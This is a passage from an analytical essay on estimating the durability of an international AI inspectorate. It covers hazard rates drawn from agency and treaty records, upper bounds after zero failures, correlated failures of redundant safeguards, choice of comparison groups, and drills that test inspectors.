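The two-year figure has to cover the time people take to notice the failure and then fix it. People notice at once when an institution is abolished, but they can miss its weakening for years, and nobody repairs an inspectorate they believe is working. If it took five years to notice and two to repair, the risk would rise from 3.8% to about 9%.

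The calculation also assumes that a replacement immediately returns the yearly risk to 0.01%. This would be true if the main danger were reckless training runs that inspectors could stop, but not if somebody had used the gap to build a dangerous model and publish its files, because no later inspectorate could recall them. The faster developers could exploit a gap, the less a quick replacement would help and the more the inspectorate's own lifespan would matter.

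### How little a quiet record proves

The risk that a new institution will fail may be substantial even if, as its supporters will point out, it has never failed. Surgeons faced the same problem in the 1990s, when some reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication nobody has seen yet can still have a substantial probability.

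If an institution has a chance *p* of failing each year, its chance of getting through *n* years without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* years without a failure, a reasonable upper bound on *p* is the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. For large *n*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*.

Eypasch and colleagues give the 3/*n* rule for more than 30 cases, so a short record needs the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten years without a failure, the formula gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 26% on the annual chance of failure. An institution with a 25% chance of failing each year, too high to call it durable, would still survive ten years nearly 6% of the time.

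The American and British testing bodies have existed for three years each. Those six institution-years without a termination cannot rule out an annual termination rate of 39%. Even the Montreal Protocol's 37 years alone cannot rule out a rate of nearly 8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.2%, as in the better rows of the table, would take about 1,500 institution-years without a termination.

A hundred similar institutions could supply those 1,500 years in 15, but their records would all cover the same 15 years. If no great power went to war in that time, the combined record would contain no evidence about how any of the institutions would cope with a war. The record for international organisations had a similar gap in the 1980s, just before the end of the Cold War more than tripled their hazard rate.

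An upper bound isn't a best estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them to make decisions. For example, a government might have to choose between two designs for an inspectorate. One has no failures in ten institution-years, so its upper bound is 26%. The other has failed five times in 100 institution-years, so its upper bound is about 10%. If the government picks the design with the lower bound, it picks the one known to fail, although the newer one might be much better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining several upper bounds gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

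It is better to start from the record of similar institutions and then adjust for the years without a termination. For example, someone could start from Lewis's annual termination rate of 3.9% and give it the weight of one termination in 26 agency-years. Ten years without a termination would lower the estimate to one in 36, or 2.8%. If they instead gave Lewis's data their full weight, 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years, the same ten years would barely change the estimate. The right weight depends on how closely the new inspectorate resembles Lewis's agencies, which is a matter of judgment.

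### Safeguards that fail together

If one institution can't be made reliable enough, one remedy is to have two. Suppose each is out of action 4% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out of action at the same time 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time, or one day in 625.

Suppose that a tenth of each institution's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a trade war between the governments that fund them. These shared failures disable both institutions 0.4% of the time. Each institution also fails separately 3.6% of the time, and those failures coincide 0.036 × 0.036 = 0.13% of the time. Both are therefore out of action about 0.53% of the time, more than three times as often as before, even though each is as reliable as it was.

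Adding more institutions with the same weakness could never bring the figure below 0.4%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection offered by several technical safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the same conditions could defeat several of them. They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different conditions from the rest, even if those techniques are individually less reliable.

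This advice holds for the two institutions above. A partner that failed 10% of the time, but for entirely separate reasons, would leave the world without either institution 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.53% for a partner that failed only 4% of the time but shared a tenth of its failures with the first. A mediocre inspectorate with its own income, backed by a different group of governments, could therefore be a better second safeguard than an excellent one that depends on the same president as the first institution.

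The tenth is an assumption, and for institutions it could easily be too low. Nuclear engineers can measure the equivalent figure for machinery by counting how often redundant parts fail together. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it at about 1% for one type of pump failure, and at about 3.5% when failures of that type were caused by the pumps' surroundings, such as heat or debris. The figure for institutions is probably also higher when the cause is external, because a war or a depression reaches all of them, while an incompetent director usually harms only one.

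Ma and colleagues report that shared failures at American nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year around the turn of the century to about three a year between 2017 and 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves engineers with less data for estimating the remaining risk. AI institutions have had hardly any failures, shared or otherwise, so forecasters will have to estimate the shared portion by asking who funds each institution, who can close it and whose cooperation it needs.

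### Which institutions to compare

The example used American agencies because Lewis's data are good, but an AI inspectorate might have more in common with another kind of institution. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains why data alone can't settle which group to use for comparison. In its example, Alfred is one of 1,000 people at a rodeo where only ten paid to get in. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on which group he is compared with, and nobody else belongs to both smaller groups.

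Like Alfred, an AI treaty body would belong to several classes at once. It would be an international organisation, restrict the strongest states as an arms treaty does, and employ inspectors as a domestic regulator does. The next table shows the worked example with four rates from the historical record, without any replacement.

| Comparison group | Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of catastrophe in 50 years |
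| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International organisations, outright endings only | 0.7% | 87% | 7% |
| American agencies, 1946–1997 | 3.9% | 46% | 23.5% |
| Four arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 4.4% | 41% | 25% |
| British public bodies, 1985–2008 | 7% | 25% | 30% |

Part of the gap between 7% and 30% also comes from different definitions of an ending, because mergers and replacements count as endings in the last group but not in the first.

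Dividing a group further changes the answer again. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) found that 10% of major organisations had ended since 1815, compared with 33% of minor ones. They call an organisation major if it has many members, strong institutions or a large staff. They also mention another dataset in which two of 76 major organisations had ended.

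Some organisations are large because they have already lasted and attracted members, so comparing a new AI treaty inspectorate with the major organisations, as the treaty's supporters would probably do, partly assumes that it will last. The inspectorate might belong in that group if governments gave it hundreds of staff from the start. The 21 major organisations that ended include the League of Nations, whose job of restraining great powers was closer to an AI treaty's than the work of most survivors is.

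Roth and Tolbert think the problem eases when someone makes thousands of predictions, because the cases on which two models disagree can show which model is wrong, but an AI treaty would be a single case. The honest course is to choose several comparison groups before looking at their rates, explain what each has in common with the proposed institution, and report the full range of results. Readers should know if a safety declaration is sound only with the most favourable group.

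### Why a constant rate is only a simplification

Real hazard rates aren't constant, since American agencies and international organisations were most at risk when fairly young. Carpenter and Lewis also found a second peak in risk at 28 years in the American data, but it may mean nothing because so few agencies were that old. A 50-year forecast relies on the part of the record with the least data.

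The average hazard rate of a group of institutions can fall with age even if none of them gets stronger. Suppose half of a group have a constant hazard rate of 1% a year and the other half 7%, for an initial average of 4%. After twenty years, most of the fragile ones have gone, and the average rate among the survivors is 2.4%. About 32% of the group last 50 years, compared with 14% if every institution had a 4% rate. In a mixed group like this, assuming a constant rate is too pessimistic about old institutions and doesn't help identify which kind a new one is.

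The hazard rate also varies with events. According to Lewis, an agency's hazard rate can rise by more than 260% in the first year of a new administration when one party takes the presidency and both houses of Congress from the other. A rate of 3% in an ordinary year would become about 11%. Someone who measured the rate only in stable years would therefore miss most of the risk in a year like that.

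Lewis also mentions a more basic limitation, which is that models like his assume every institution will eventually end, while some might last indefinitely. This matters less than the early peak for a forecast of twenty or fifty years.

### Better evidence than elapsed time

Surviving a severe shock is much stronger evidence that an institution is sturdy than surviving a quiet year. Suppose an inspectorate initially seems equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. In a quiet year, a sturdy inspectorate has a 0.2% chance of failing and a fragile one has a 2% chance. In a severe shock, the chances are 5% and 50%.

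Ten quiet years raise the probability that the inspectorate is sturdy from 50% to only 55%, because a fragile one would probably have survived them too. Surviving one severe shock instead raises it to 66%, about as much as 35 quiet years would. Surviving three such shocks raises it to 87%, if they test different things.

The numbers are again invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Surviving a test is informative when a weak institution would probably have failed it. A new president who supports the inspectorate hardly tests it. The size of the shock also matters. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of ending rises with the share of its members that leave, so surviving the loss of one member in fifty is weaker evidence of durability than surviving the loss of ten in fifty.

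How an institution survived also matters. According to the same study, dominant regional powers often return to an organisation after it reforms. Their return could be a sign of resilience, or the reform could have removed whatever the powerful member objected to. An AI treaty that won back a leading state by dropping inspections would still exist but no longer serve its purpose.

An institution may also have survived because of people who have since left. *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* compares how NATO, the UN climate convention and the World Trade Organization responded to President Trump's hostility. The organisations' ability to respond depended on their leadership, structure, powers and outside allies. A skilful secretary-general may be gone by the next shock, even though the structure and powers may remain.

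The two testing institutes have been through only one kind of shock, a change of government, so their record is weak evidence of how they would cope with a severe recession or a war between major powers.

Of the things a judge can check before a shock arrives, funding is the easiest. Lewis suggests that budgetary devices might protect a policy better than an agency's structure does, though he didn't test this. He did find that a separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference to an agency's survival, which makes sense because Congress votes on such a line every year. Money already in an account that only the inspectorate can draw on would be a stronger safeguard than money promised for later years, which Congress can cancel. A reserve covering two years' costs would let inspectors keep working through most budget disputes, but it wouldn't protect them from a law abolishing the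 inspectorate.

Past violations are also useful evidence. An inspectorate might never have caught anyone because developers comply or because it misses violations. One that has caught a serious violation and got it corrected has shown that it can do both. The correction of the CFC-11 violation is therefore better evidence for the Montreal Protocol than several years without a reported violation, even though the violation itself was bad news.

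Governments could run drills to find out whether inspectors can spot a violation, rather than waiting for a real one. For example, a trusted team could hide a harmless training run in a data centre without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors found all of the first 30 hidden runs, the chance of missing a similar one would probably be below 10%, again by the 3/*n* rule. A government could run 30 drills in a year or two, which is much faster than waiting for 30 years of historical evidence.

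Drills could test replacement as well. Officials could freeze the inspectorate's budget on paper, remove its director for a month, or ask a backup body to take over its work, and then measure how long inspections stopped. The result would be closer to a measurement than the two-year guess in the worked example. But staff behave better when they suspect a test, and the people who design one will hide things only in ways they have thought of. Drills also can't show what a great power would do if it actually wanted the inspectors out.

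### The charge of false precision

Someone could fairly object that this arithmetic makes guesswork look like science. The 23.5% figure depends on an invented risk of 1% a year after the inspectorate fails. If the true risk were 0.1% a year, the total over 50 years would be about 3%. If it were 10%, the total would be about 77%. That range is far wider than the one between the comparison groups, so the annual risk is the most important number in the calculation, and it doesn't come from the historical record. A minister who wanted to make a safety declaration could choose convenient inputs and present the result as a finding.

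But the minister is already making these assumptions. Anyone who says the world is safe because an inspectorate is watching is assuming something about how long the inspectorate will last, what would happen without it and what would replace it. Writing these assumptions down as numbers lets other people see and challenge them.

The calculation is probably most useful in reverse. Suppose a government declares that the risk over the next 50 years is below 1%, and that its inspectorate has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year. If it has no plan to replace the inspectorate, and the risk is 0.01% a year while the inspectorate works, the declaration can be true only if the risk after a failure is below about 0.2% a year. If the government can't explain why it believes that, it needs a replacement plan or shouldn't make the declaration yet.

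The objection still applies to how people use such numbers. If a headline gives a single percentage, people will soon repeat it without its assumptions. Whoever publishes the calculation should give ranges, say which inputs are guesses, and avoid decimal places that the evidence can't support. Comparisons between options are more reliable than estimates of total risk. In this model, replacing the inspectorate in two years instead of never makes the world safer whether the risk after a failure is 0.1% or 10% a year, so a government can act on that comparison without knowing the exact risk.
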